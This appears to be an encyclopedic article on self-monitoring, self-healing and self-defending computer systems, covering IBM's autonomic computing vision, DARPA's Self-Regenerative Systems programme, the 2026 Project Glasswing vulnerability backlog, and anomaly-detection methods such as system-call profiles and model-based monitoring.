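# Self-monitoring, self-correcting and self-defending information systems

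## What is a system that monitors, corrects and defends itself?

A self-managing computer system monitors its own operation, repairs some of the damage it finds and resists attack, while people set its goals but don't do the routine work. Parts of the idea are old. By 2003, decades of work on fault tolerance had given IBM's mainframe servers a mean time to failure of several decades. In 2001 IBM proposed extending self-management to whole installations of servers, databases and networks from different makers, because it expected them to outgrow people's ability to configure and repair them by hand. It called this *autonomic computing*, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. DARPA, the US defence research agency, was already funding related work.

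In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) divide self-management into four properties. Self-configuration means installing and setting up components from a statement of what the administrator wants, without instructions on how to do it. A new component registers itself, and the rest of the system adjusts to it. Self-optimisation is continual tuning. Large database programs of the time had hundreds of adjustable settings that few people knew how to choose, so the software would experiment with them itself. Self-healing means detecting, diagnosing and repairing faults without a person stepping in. Self-protection means defending against deliberate attacks and against cascading failures (one breakdown setting off the next) that self-healing has not contained. In *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, Huebscher and McCann (2008) extend self-protection to mistakes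 by well-meaning users, such as deleting an important file.

Kephart and Chess expected separate product teams to build these properties one at a time, with the boundaries between them fading later. The boundaries are blurry anyway, because in the first few seconds a server crash caused by a bug can look identical to one caused by an attack.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, although the words mean much the same thing in everyday speech. The definitions here come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which tried to give reliability engineers and security researchers a shared vocabulary. A failure occurs when the service that users receive stops being correct. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged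 or hypothesized cause" of an error.

Suppose an accounting program has a flaw that drops a digit from any amount above $1,000. The flaw is a fault, and it lies dormant as long as the program handles only smaller amounts. When a bill for $1,102.98 comes in, the fault becomes active and the program stores $102.98 in memory. That wrong number is an error, and it leads to a failure if the customer receives a bill for that amount.

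Many errors never reach a user. The program may overwrite the wrong number before anything uses it, or a second copy of the calculation may supply the right one. A self-correcting system is most useful in the time between an error occurring and a user encountering it. The fault behind an error is described as "hypothesized" because instruments can register a wrong value or a missing reply, but a person or program must infer the fault that caused it, and that inference can be wrong.

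The chain also extends from a component to the systems that depend on it. A disk's failure is a fault in the database that uses the disk, and the database's failure is a fault for the shop that takes orders through it. So whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

Avižienis and colleagues define failure relative to what the system is for, which the written specification may describe badly. A program can therefore meet its specification exactly and still fail its users. This is a problem for any automatic checker, because it can check the program only against the specification or something derived from it.

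Faults can be accidental or malicious. Worn parts, cosmic rays, typing errors and bad design decisions are accidental in the loose sense that nobody meant harm. An attack is a malicious external fault, and it usually depends on a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that allows an external one to do damage. The vulnerability is typically an innocent mistake, such as a programmer's failure to check the length of an input, even though the exploit that uses it is malicious. The classification also covers an intruder who heats memory chips with a hairdryer until they produce errors that open a security hole.

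The distinction matters in practice because attackers, unlike hardware faults, follow a strategy. Bishop, Carvalho and colleagues (2011), in *Resilience is More than Availability*, point out that duplicate machines protect against broken hardware, but if every machine runs the same program, an attacker who can bring down one can bring down all of them.

### Reliability, fault tolerance, security and resilience

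Reliability is continuity of correct service, and availability is readiness to provide it. A web server that crashes once an hour and recovers within a second is available more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but it is not reliable. Fault tolerance supports both properties by avoiding failures when faults are present. Security combines availability to authorised users with confidentiality and integrity, where integrity means the absence of unauthorised alterations.

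Avižienis and colleagues distinguish maintenance from fault tolerance because maintenance involves an outside agent, such as a repairman or a remote reload of the software. They add that repair becomes a form of fault tolerance if one draws the boundary around the system and its repairers together. This is a good way to understand self-healing, in which the repairer is a program inside the boundary.

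Resilience is the ability to keep or restore essential service under faults, attacks and unforeseen conditions. It is broader than fault tolerance, whose designers must assume which kinds of fault will occur. It also allows for a dip in service, provided the system recovers. Bishop and colleagues compare a resilient system to grass, which bends under a load and springs back. They compare a merely robust system to a brick building, which withstands a storm but keeps any damage until someone repairs it.

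Researchers use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. Bishop and colleagues found "resilience", "robustness" and "survivability" used interchangeably, sometimes within a single paper. They also criticise a US Department of Homeland Security definition that requires a system to sustain agreed service levels but barely covers recovery. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *cyber resiliency* more broadly, including the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks.

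A more serious complaint is that much of the research measures only availability. Bishop and colleagues imagine a network that stops encrypting messages when its processors are overloaded. Traffic keeps flowing, so the network scores well on availability, but its users' messages are no longer confidential. Confidentiality is also hard to restore, because a system can replace a stolen session key but cannot make published data private again.

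*Cognitive resilience*, as applied to computers, is a descriptive label, not a settled engineering term. It means resilience that comes from a system's reasoning about a model of its own goals, structure and behaviour, rather than from fixed responses. In psychology, the phrase refers instead to the resilience of a person's thinking. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* uses it to mean a person's capacity to overcome the effects of setbacks and stress on mental performance. *Cognitive Reserve and Related Constructs*, which deals with ageing, uses it to mean the ability to maintain that performance despite adverse changes in the brain.

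### The control loop

Kephart and Chess build their systems out of pairs. Each pair has a *managed element*, which is something ordinary such as a database, printer or web server, and an *autonomic manager*, which is a program that watches the managed element and changes it. The manager repeats four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) that all draw on a shared store of knowledge. Engineers abbreviate this to the MAPE-K loop.

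Monitoring starts with sensors. On a web server that has become slow, these might report response times, disk and network use, and processor load. Operating systems such as Linux already publish some of these figures. Others require extra code inside the program, for example to record each call to a particular function. One problem can set off hundreds of messages, so in the scheme shown in slides from IBM (2004), the monitoring step also correlates individual events into a *symptom*. The next step then receives "overloaded server" instead of a list of slow requests.

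Analysis determines whether the symptom calls for a change. Planning creates or selects a sequence of actions to make that change. Execution carries out the plan through *effectors*, the controls that the managed element exposes. An effector may alter one configuration setting or add servers to a cluster. The manager can change the element only through its effectors, so without them it can only monitor.

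The knowledge store holds the administrator's policies, logs of past behaviour and often a model of the managed element. It may also hold a symptom database, which pairs known log patterns with known remedies. *The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004) gives a minimal example of the whole loop. The manager receives an event reporting that an application has stopped. It retrieves the state of a service named X, evaluates a policy whose condition is that X is running, and restarts the application.

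How the manager chooses an action depends on the form of its policies. White, Hanson and colleagues (2004), in *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing*, distinguish three forms, and use response time to illustrate them:

- An *action policy* is a rule. If the response time exceeds two seconds, increase the server's share of the processor by 5 per cent.
- A *goal policy* states only the result: the response time must not exceed two seconds. The manager needs enough of a model to work out how to get there.
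- A *utility function* ranks the possible states, usually by giving each a number, and the manager looks for the best state it can reach.

The differences show up when resources run short. Suppose that the web servers and the application servers behind them are both slow, and there are not enough spare machines for both. Two action rules then fire at once and assign the same machines to different servers. Huebscher and McCann note that such conflicts are hard to detect when administrators write the rules, and that some appear only while the system is running. If a goal policy instead sets response-time targets of two seconds for the web servers and one second for the application servers, every state that misses either target counts as bad, and the manager cannot tell which is least bad. A utility function *U*(*w*, *a*) scores each pair of response times, *w* for the web servers and *a* for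 the application servers, so the manager can compare the possible divisions of the spare machines and pick the highest-scoring one. However, someone has to put a number on everything that matters, which Huebscher and McCann consider extremely hard.

With a model of the managed element, the manager can also test a proposed change on the model first and apply it to the real system only if the result violates no constraint. The word "cognitive" refers to this sort of reasoning, which Telford's restart rule lacks. However, the model always lags a little behind the system, so a manager may try to help a server that has already recovered from an overload.

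### An upgrade that goes wrong

Kephart and Chess illustrate the idea with a thought experiment about an accounting system that upgrades itself. The example shows how the parts work together.

The system finds an upgrade, determines that it is worthwhile and installs its five new software modules. It then runs regression tests, which compare the new version's output with the old version's. Two of the three amounts match, $167.43 and $51.27, but the third should be $1102.98 and the new version produces $102.98. Within minutes of the installation, the tests find faulty output in three of the five modules, and the system immediately goes back to the old version.

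Service is now safe, but the cause is still unknown. Three modules look faulty, but a module with sound code also produces wrong output if another module gives it a wrong number. A component that Kephart and Chess call the *problem determiner* therefore obtains a map of the dependencies between modules, reads the log files and infers which of the three is at fault. It then files a problem ticket containing its diagnosis. A programmer fixes the faulty module, and later upgrades can use the corrected version.

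Every step up to and including the ticket is automatic, but a person has to correct the code. The system has restored correct service without removing the fault, so by the strict definition it has not healed itself. Kephart and Chess describe a fuller version, in which the system matches its diagnosis against known patches, installs the right one and retests. That version alerts a programmer only if no patch exists, but people still wrote the patches it installs.

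The example also assumes that the old output is correct. If the old version had been wrong and the upgrade right, the test would still have raised the alarm, and the system would have gone back to the faulty version.

### From collecting data to acting on it

Kephart and Chess expected automation to arrive in stages. Programs would first collect information for human administrators, then suggest courses of action and, as people came to trust them, take over the lower-level decisions. *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (Ganek and Corbi, 2003) presents IBM's version of this progression as a five-level scale.

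| Level | Who analyses | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Staff, one component at a time | Staff | Staff |
| 2. Managed | Staff, with data from many components on a few screens | Staff | Staff |
| 3. Predictive | The system, which recommends actions | Staff, who approve or refuse | Staff |
| 4. Adaptive | The system | The system, within agreed service levels | The system |
| 5. Autonomic | The system | The system, under business policies that staff can alter | The system |

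The big step is from level 3 to level 4, where people no longer approve each action. Few organisations were close to it at the time. On his own similar scale, Telford placed most of IBM's customers in 2004 at adjustable settings and hand-written scripts, which rank below any kind of policy.

Huebscher and McCann found the five levels too vague, and too closely modelled on business computing, to sort the research they surveyed. A single grade can also mislead because one system may operate at different levels for different jobs. The accounting system withdraws an upgrade on its own, which is at least level 4 behaviour, but it only provides a diagnosis when the code needs fixing. People still write the policies at level 5, and Kephart and Chess warn that a mistake in a policy does far more damage once a machine carries it out everywhere. This is one reason to limit what the machine may do.

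Huebscher and McCann also suggest a step beyond the top of the scale. In most, perhaps all, of the systems they examined, the logic for deciding what to do and when was more or less fixed, and only its input data changed. A "closed-loop" system would also revise that logic, based on how well it had worked.

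## Why build resilience in instead of relying on human maintainers?

IBM's case for self-managing systems depends on a forecast about labour. In October 2001 it published a manifesto calling software complexity the main obstacle to further progress in the IT industry. Fifteen months later, in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess summarised the manifesto and supplied the missing steps in its argument.

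The first reason given was the size of the systems. Single applications already ran to tens of millions of lines of code, and companies were joining systems from several makers and connecting them to other firms over the internet. Merging two such systems could take expert programmers months. A serious customer problem could occupy a team for weeks, and sometimes the problem disappeared before anyone found the cause.

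Kephart and Chess's second premise was that systems would become too large for even the best integrators to install, tune and maintain, and that demands on those systems would change too fast for people to respond in time.

Kephart and Chess argued that better programming would not be enough. New programming languages had let architects design larger systems, so part of each improvement in method had gone into making systems bigger. As the number of connected parts grew, designers could foresee fewer of the interactions between them, and someone or something would have to handle the rest while the system was running. Since people could not, Kephart and Chess concluded that self-management was the "only option remaining".

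Each premise is plausible but thinly supported. The weeks and months are illustrations, not measurements, and IBM had a commercial interest in the conclusion. Kephart (2005) warned in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* that, if complexity kept growing at its current rate, even the most skilled professionals might find their systems impossible to administer "within a few years". That did not happen. Organisations still employ people to run their systems, though with far more automation than in 2005. So the weaker claim, that administrators would need much more automatic help, has held up better than the claim that they would soon be overwhelmed.

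### What "cognitive" was meant to add

DARPA's computing research office had the same complaint and was also concerned about security. In *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision*, Brachman and Lemnios (2002) argued that cheap processors and memory had encouraged designers to build systems that people could barely understand or maintain. Most of a system's lifetime cost now came after production. Complexity also created more openings for intruders and more places where accidents could start. Maintainers therefore had more problems to handle in systems they were less able to understand.

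Brachman and Lemnios, the office's director and deputy director, wanted systems to take more responsibility for their own behaviour and maintenance. They also wanted systems to respond well to surprises, which IBM's simpler examples did not do. Such a system would probably need a combination of reactive, deliberative and reflective processes. They did not define the three closely, but a web server that slows down every afternoon can illustrate the difference.

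A reactive process follows a fixed rule, such as restarting the server whenever replies are slow. A deliberative process uses a model to compare options before acting, such as restarting the server or adding a second one. A reflective process examines the system's own reasoning. If each restart has helped for only ten minutes, it might treat that as evidence against the original diagnosis and search for another cause, such as a backup job that starts at the same hour.

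Reflection is the distinctive part, and it requires the system to have a model of itself as well as of the equipment it manages, including a record of what it tried and why. Brachman and Lemnios hoped that such a system could explain its actions, abandon unproductive lines of reasoning and anticipate the next anomaly after one mistake. People without specialist training would be able to configure and operate it.

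They gave three reasons for thinking the time was right. Hardware would soon match the computing power of animal brains and perhaps human ones, neuroscience had produced new models of how the brain works, and AI had succeeded in practical jobs such as controlling deep-space missions. They conceded that none was decisive. The first two have little bearing on whether a program can diagnose a slow database, and only the third was evidence of machines managing machines. Even so, the office's first priority was software assistants for executives and military commanders. A separate DARPA programme took up self-repair.

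### The Self-Regenerative Systems programme

In 2003 DARPA invited proposals for Self-Regenerative Systems, a programme for military computers that must keep working under attack. Earlier research had adapted fault-tolerance methods to intrusions, so that a system could lose some parts to an attacker and carry on with others. DARPA objected that this only postpones defeat, because a persistent attacker will eventually exhaust the finite supply of spare parts.

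Suppose a service runs on seven copies of a program and accepts the majority answer, so it still works with three copies broken. Let *s* be the number of broken copies it can tolerate, *a* the number an attacker breaks each day and *r* the number the system restores each day. If *a* is greater than *r*, the service reaches its limit in about *s*/(*a* − *r*) days. With *s* = 3, *a* = 1 and *r* = 0, that takes three days, and the next break-in leaves the service without a working majority. Doubling *s* to six adds three more days. If *r* is at least as large as *a*, the service can stay within its limit indefinitely.

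Fast restoration isn't enough, though, because an attacker can use the same exploit against a restored copy with the same vulnerability, and will need less time to break it. DARPA therefore wanted regeneration to improve the system's protection, with the software finding and fixing its own vulnerabilities and bugs. Reliability would then rise during service and eventually exceed its level on the first day. The same mechanisms were supposed to counter the fragility that develops when nobody performs routine maintenance.

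DARPA described systems that monitor, correct and defend themselves as a fourth generation of security technology. The first generation consisted of protections such as encryption and access control. The second added intrusion detection and barriers at the network's edge, and the third added monitors that limit or repair damage while a program runs. The fourth would add reasoning, learning and introspection, and borrow diversity and immune responses from biology.

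In April 2004, DARPA announced 11 projects in four research areas (DARPA, 2004). Each project was planned to last 18 months, with an expected contract of between $815,000 and $1.35 million. The call for proposals had set a pass mark for each area.

| Research area | Approach | Projects | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologically inspired diversity | Generate many versions of a component that do the same job but have different weaknesses | University of Virginia; Global InfoTek | 100 equivalent versions, with no more than 33 sharing the same deficiency |
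| Cognitive immunity and self-healing | Recognise damage, reason about its cause and choose a countermeasure | MIT (three projects); Honeywell | Correct diagnosis of at least 10% of root causes, and effective automatic correction for at least half of those diagnoses |
| Granular, scalable redundancy | Keep copies consistent with much less delay | Carnegie Mellon; Johns Hopkins; Cornell | On central servers, a threefold cut in delay while tolerating up to five Byzantine faults; in networks of 100 to 10,000 participants, a fifteenfold cut |
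| Reasoning about insider threats | Infer what a user is trying to do and detect harmful intentions | MIT; Telcordia | At least 10% of insider attacks thwarted or delayed |

The limit of 33 versions matches a result from the work on redundancy. A Byzantine fault is one in which a part behaves arbitrarily and may send conflicting information to other parts. Standard methods of reaching agreement despite such faults need at least 3*f* + 1 copies to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so 100 copies can tolerate up to 33. If each copy ran a different version and the diversity project only just met its target, an attack on one shared weakness would still leave enough sound copies to reach agreement.

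The self-healing target was much more modest. A system could pass by correcting 5 per cent of its problems (half of 10 per cent). DARPA presented the first-phase targets as the minimum needed for confidence that the idea was feasible, and said that a second phase would demand far more. The long-term goal, for the end of that possible second phase, was 100 per cent availability of critical functions under sustained attack.

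A 5 per cent success rate can still be useful if the system recognises which problems it can solve and leaves the others alone. But the published target set no limit on wrong diagnoses or harmful repairs. A program that fixed one problem in twenty and made three others worse could have met it. The contractors also tested their own technologies at their own facilities, although DARPA asked them to document the tests well enough for others to repeat. The programme's targets show that its sponsors thought routine self-repair was still far off in 2003.

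### What became of autonomic computing

IBM's initiative grew quickly at first. By 2005, according to Kephart, at least 100 IBM researchers were working on it, Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft had related programmes, and there had been more than 20 workshops and conferences on the subject in two years. Self-managing features were steadily entering commercial products, but most belonged to individual components, such as databases and storage systems, and work on those had begun decades before the manifesto.

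Getting such components to manage a whole installation together was the new part of the vision, and it proved difficult. Kephart gives the example of a database that must answer a set number of queries per minute and also complete a full backup every 24 hours. One part of its manager calculates that queries need 25 per cent more bandwidth and 10 per cent more memory. Another determines that the backup must start immediately at high priority. The manager can't easily detect whether these decisions conflict, because they are expressed in different terms and may have been made at slightly different times.

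Learning raised further problems because a program usually finds good settings by trying bad ones too, which is acceptable in a laboratory but not on a company's order system. Kephart also thought a learning program could train quickly enough only if it handled at most one or two dozen of a database's hundreds of settings. When several managers learn at once, each changes the conditions the others are learning about, and the process may never settle. These difficulties weaken the original argument, because the managers meant to relieve people of complexity were adding interactions that nobody fully understood.

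In *Fulfilling the Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2010), Simon Dobson, Roy Sterritt and colleagues credited the field with many impressive achievements but judged its original vision unfulfilled and called for a more comprehensive engineering approach. Engineers now seldom use the term "autonomic computing" in everyday work, but parts of the idea have become common. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters of machines, continually compares the actual state with the one an operator has requested and acts to correct any difference. This is a narrow form of IBM's loop, and people still design the services, set the targets and handle much of what falls outside them.

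### Can human maintainers keep up in 2026?

AI has since allowed an unusually direct test of the premise about human capacity. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to scan open-source projects, reports the results to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, and publishes running totals on a dashboard. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserved the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

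| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have been patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers sped up, and the number of patches grew more than sixfold while the number of reports roughly tripled. The backlog still tripled because there were far more reports than patches to begin with. The patches on the dashboard are published fixes, which users may not have installed.

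Findings faced a longer queue before they reached maintainers. By November the models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. Anthropic calls this human review the "rate limiting step" and says many confirmed flaws have gone unreported for lack of capacity. Of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers, 3,225 went directly, without the same independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

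The 12 per cent figure makes the backlog look worse than it is, because many of the reports were probably less than two months old. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that entries in Anthropic's disclosure ledger rose from 2,736 in early September to 7,349 in early November. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some serious flaws have passed its 90-day deadline without publication, and it gives their maintainers another 30 days.

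VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counts only 217 fixes in the ledger, 15 of them since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traces the discrepancy to two different measures. The 217 are findings with the status "fixed" in the ledger. The 629 is the better measure of repair because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied.

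VulnCheck's objections to the quality of the reports are stronger. It found about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The 94.2 per cent figure is not enough to refute these objections, because it covers only the findings that firms reviewed and counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen reports that since late October curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

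The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) had raised a broader doubt in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found it odd that so few of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking readers to trust figures without details. The company now names flaws once their disclosure window closes, including serious ones in OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. Outsiders can check these, but most of the ledger still consists of cryptographic fingerprints, which let them verify later that Anthropic hasn't altered a finding but reveal nothing about it in the meantime.

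Even on the critics' account, human attention is scarce, because rejecting a false report takes time. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. By October, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the best models could find over 85 per cent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, compared with under 20 per cent at the start of 2025. The number of people able to judge the results and repair the flaws did not grow nearly as fast.

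That still doesn't establish IBM's conclusion. The same update in May reported that companies using another Claude model had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because, Anthropic said, they were fixing their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. These organisations have paid staff and control their own releases. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller AI-assisted search, says it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and that 80 per cent of the flaws now have fixes. He checks each finding and attaches reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. His results are self-reported and very small in scale, but they suggest that better reports and better-staffed projects could clear much of the backlog without giving software the authority to repair itself.

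The stronger argument for automation is that maintainers are getting less time to fix flaws. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic will cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. It is doing so because separate models increasingly find the same bug, which means a flaw that one company's model finds may not stay private for three months. The company also says models can help write fixes, but it allows longer for flaws in critical infrastructure and shared technical standards, where writing the code is only part of the work.

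### Simpler systems or skilled people

Proponents cite complexity as a reason to make systems manage themselves, but it is also a reason to build simpler systems. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of program verification, said in his 1980 Turing Award lecture that designers can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that none are obvious, and that the first is far harder. Engineers who favour *correctness by construction* try to keep faults out from the start by writing a precise specification, then developing the program in small steps and checking each one. On this view, a self-healing layer treats the symptoms and adds another large program that can itself fail.

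Glasswing's findings considerably support this position. Well over half of the formal vulnerability records that Anthropic lists are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside its allotted memory or uses memory it has already released. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors unless the programmer deliberately turns off the protection. Eliminating the whole class would spare maintainers thousands of separate repairs.

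A safer language would not prevent every flaw. The list also includes a flaw in the wolfSSL cryptography library that let an attacker forge security certificates, and one in the messaging program Rocket.Chat that let an attacker bypass the login and gain an administrator's permissions. Both mistakes are possible in a safer language. Someone also has to rewrite the old code, and correct software still runs on hardware that breaks and in installations whose demands change. Kephart and Chess's point about programming languages applies here too, since customers may ask for more software if better methods make it cheaper to build correctly. Mathematical verification can remove faults from a small core, but it depends on a specification that may be wrong.

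The other rival answer is that people keep complex systems running rather than being their weak point. Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that such systems always contain flaws and normally run in a partly broken state. They keep working because practitioners notice trouble, improvise and shift resources before a failure spreads. Accident reports record the occasions when this failed and usually omit the many when it worked, so counting human errors is a misleading guide to how a system would run without people. David Woods, who studies how people and machines work together, uses the term *graceful extensibility* for a system's capacity to stretch when events go beyond what its designers planned for. He and Cook would build that capacity by giving operators tools to see what is happening and enough slack to act.

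In May, according to Cornelißen, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg examined five findings labelled as confirmed. After hours of checking, only one remained, a low-severity vulnerability. Deciding whether a bug matters requires knowing what a program is for, who uses it and what its developers have promised, and much of that isn't in the code.

But skilled people are scarce, and they can't respond to a failing disk within milliseconds or read 38,000 reports. Cook and Woods can accept this, and Kephart and Chess never proposed removing the people who set goals. They disagree about surprises. If software takes over routine repairs, its operators get less practice and work with the system mainly when something unusual has happened, which is when they most need to understand it. Brachman and Lemnios hoped that reflection would let the software handle such cases itself. To do so, it would have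 to recognise when events had gone beyond its own model, using a model that might be wrong about those same events.

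## How can a system tell that something is wrong with it?

Every detector compares what a system does with an expectation of what it should do. The expectation may be a single rule, such as a two-second limit on a server's response time, or a model of a whole program. A detector flags harmless events if the expectation is too strict and misses errors if it is too loose. Detectors differ mainly in where the expectation comes from. An engineer may write it down, software may learn it from past behaviour, or it may follow from the system's design.

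The observations usually come from logs and traces. In *Self-Defence of Information Systems in Cyber-Space*, Couture, Charpentier and colleagues explain how a Canadian defence project makes raw traces small enough to compare quickly by removing noise, such as routine memory management, and replacing familiar sequences with short descriptions. The researchers also have to align the clocks of different processors, or a message may appear to arrive before it was sent.

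### Written rules and learned invariants

The simplest written expectation is an *assertion*, a condition that a programmer puts into the code and the program tests as it runs. In the accounting example, an assertion that the stored amount equals the amount on the bill would catch the dropped digit before any customer saw it. A *runtime monitor* watches a running system from outside its code and reports or blocks violations of a stated property. In the 1990s the security researchers Fink, Levitt and Ko specified which operations certain powerful Unix programs were allowed to perform, so that any other operation counted as a violation.

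When a program breaks a written rule, the alarm is easy to interpret because it identifies the rule. But the rules cover only what their writers thought of, and few programs have a complete set.

Software can learn some of a program's invariants, the conditions that hold whenever the program runs correctly. Daikon, a tool by Michael Ernst and colleagues, records the values of variables over many runs and checks them against a list of candidate conditions, such as "x is never zero" or "x is less than y". It discards every candidate that a run contradicts or that could easily have held by chance. Some repair systems later used violated invariants to generate patches.

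The reliability of a learned invariant depends on the training runs. If every bill in those runs was below $1,000, the system may learn "the amount is less than 1,000" as an invariant, and the first larger bill will set off a false alarm. Worse, if the program was already faulty during training, the system treats the faulty behaviour as normal.

### A profile of normal behaviour

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) borrows an idea from immunology. An immune system can attack a microbe it has never encountered because it distinguishes the body's own cells from everything else. The paper defines an equivalent "self" for a running program using system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. It uses system calls because a program can do little damage without them.

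A whole run of a program may produce a sequence of calls that nobody has seen before, but the order of calls over short stretches turned out to be very regular. The method therefore records only which calls follow which within a short window. Suppose a normal run consists of these eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (The call mmap maps a file into memory, and getrlimit asks how much of a resource the program may use.) Looking three calls ahead gives this profile:

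| Call | Next call | Second call after it | Third call after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Suppose a later run has "open" instead of "mmap" as its fourth call. Four pairs in the new run are missing from the profile, including "open" directly followed by another "open". A trace of *L* calls with a lookahead of *k* contains *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs. Here that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22 per cent.

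Forrest and colleagues tested the method on sendmail, a mail program that was a frequent target of attacks. They wrote 112 messages to exercise as many of its normal functions as possible, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the resulting profile had only about 1,500 entries, and almost all of them appeared within the first 3,000 calls. They then ran attacks, errors and other programs against it. These are the mismatch rates for a window of 11 calls:

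| Activity | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| Normal sendmail | 0% |
| Other ordinary programs | 4.7% to 38.0% |
| Attack that appends mail to a protected file | 5.2% |
| Attack that overflows a buffer through the system log (four runs) | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| Attack on the printing program lpr, against lpr's own profile | 2.2% |
| Attack through an old "decode" mail alias | 0.3% |
| Two failed attacks | 0.6% and 2.7% |
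| Forwarding loop, a harmless configuration mistake | 2.3% |

All the attacks produced mismatches, although the detector had no description of any of them. But the score is a poor guide to danger. The forwarding loop scored higher than the successful decode attack, so a threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag the loop. The zero for normal mail is also weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because the researchers kept adding mismatches from normal messages to the profile until none remained. They left measuring the false alarm rate on a busy mail server to future work.

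The profile also ignores the arguments of each call, so opening a password file looks the same as opening a mailbox. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss intruders who log in with someone else's password and attackers who seize a file just before a program restricts access to it. An attacker who knows what behavior a detector treats as normal can also try to imitate that behavior.

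### Why most alarms can be false

Sendmail made 1.5 million system calls to handle 112 messages. When attacks are rare among so many events, even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Doctors know this base-rate problem from screening healthy people for rare diseases, and Stefan Axelsson, a Swedish computer scientist, applied it to intrusion detection in 1999.

Take a system with a million events a day, 20 of them malicious. The detector flags 99 per cent of malicious events and has a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, meaning that it flags one harmless event in a thousand. It then raises 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 true alarms and 0.001 × 999,980 ≈ 1,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

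19.8 / (19.8 + 1,000) ≈ 2%.

Better detection barely helps, because even if the detector caught all 20 malicious events, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. The false alarm rate has to fall instead. For half the alarms to be real, the number of false alarms must also be 19.8, which gives a rate of 19.8/999,980, or about 0.002 per cent. At that rate, one harmless event in 50,000 triggers an alarm, a fiftieth of the original detector's rate.

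Engineers can reduce false alarms by accepting a lower detection rate, because an attack usually consists of several events and a detector has to flag only one of them. If an attack has ten events and the detector catches each with a probability of 30 per cent, independently of the others, it still catches the attack 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Engineers can also require detectors to agree before raising an alarm. Two independent detectors with the original error rates would jointly flag about one harmless event a day and still catch 19.6 of the 20 malicious ones. In practice, detectors are seldom independent. A software update, for example, can make a program's system calls and network traffic look unusual at the same moment.

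### Comparing a program with its design

A statistical profile treats unusual behaviour as suspect even when the program is allowed to do it. Howard Shrobe, Robert Laddaga and colleagues at MIT and the company Teknowledge built a system called AWDRAT for DARPA's Self-Regenerative Systems programme. AWDRAT instead compares a program with a model of what its designers intended. Engineers can usually attach it to existing software without changing the source code.

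The model divides the program into components and shows how data and control pass between them. Each component has conditions that must hold before it starts and after it finishes, and lists of permitted and forbidden events. AWDRAT uses this model to generate *wrappers*, code that surrounds the program's functions and reports each call. Other wrappers intercept attempts to write files or open network connections.

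As the program runs, AWDRAT steps through the model. When a component's inputs arrive, AWDRAT checks the component's starting conditions and marks it as ready. When the program makes a matching call, AWDRAT marks the component as running, and when the call ends, it checks the finishing conditions. If a condition fails, or an event occurs that no running component permits, AWDRAT suspends the program and starts a diagnosis.

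AWDRAT diagnoses problems using the chain of assumptions behind each prediction. Suppose the model predicts that loading an image will leave the program's data unchanged, but the data changes. The prediction assumed that the loading component was working normally. AWDRAT looks for ways one or more components could have failed that would explain the change, such as a corrupted image hijacking the loader. It combines these explanations with estimates of how likely each kind of attack is, and calculates the probability that an attacker has compromised each file, code library or other resource.

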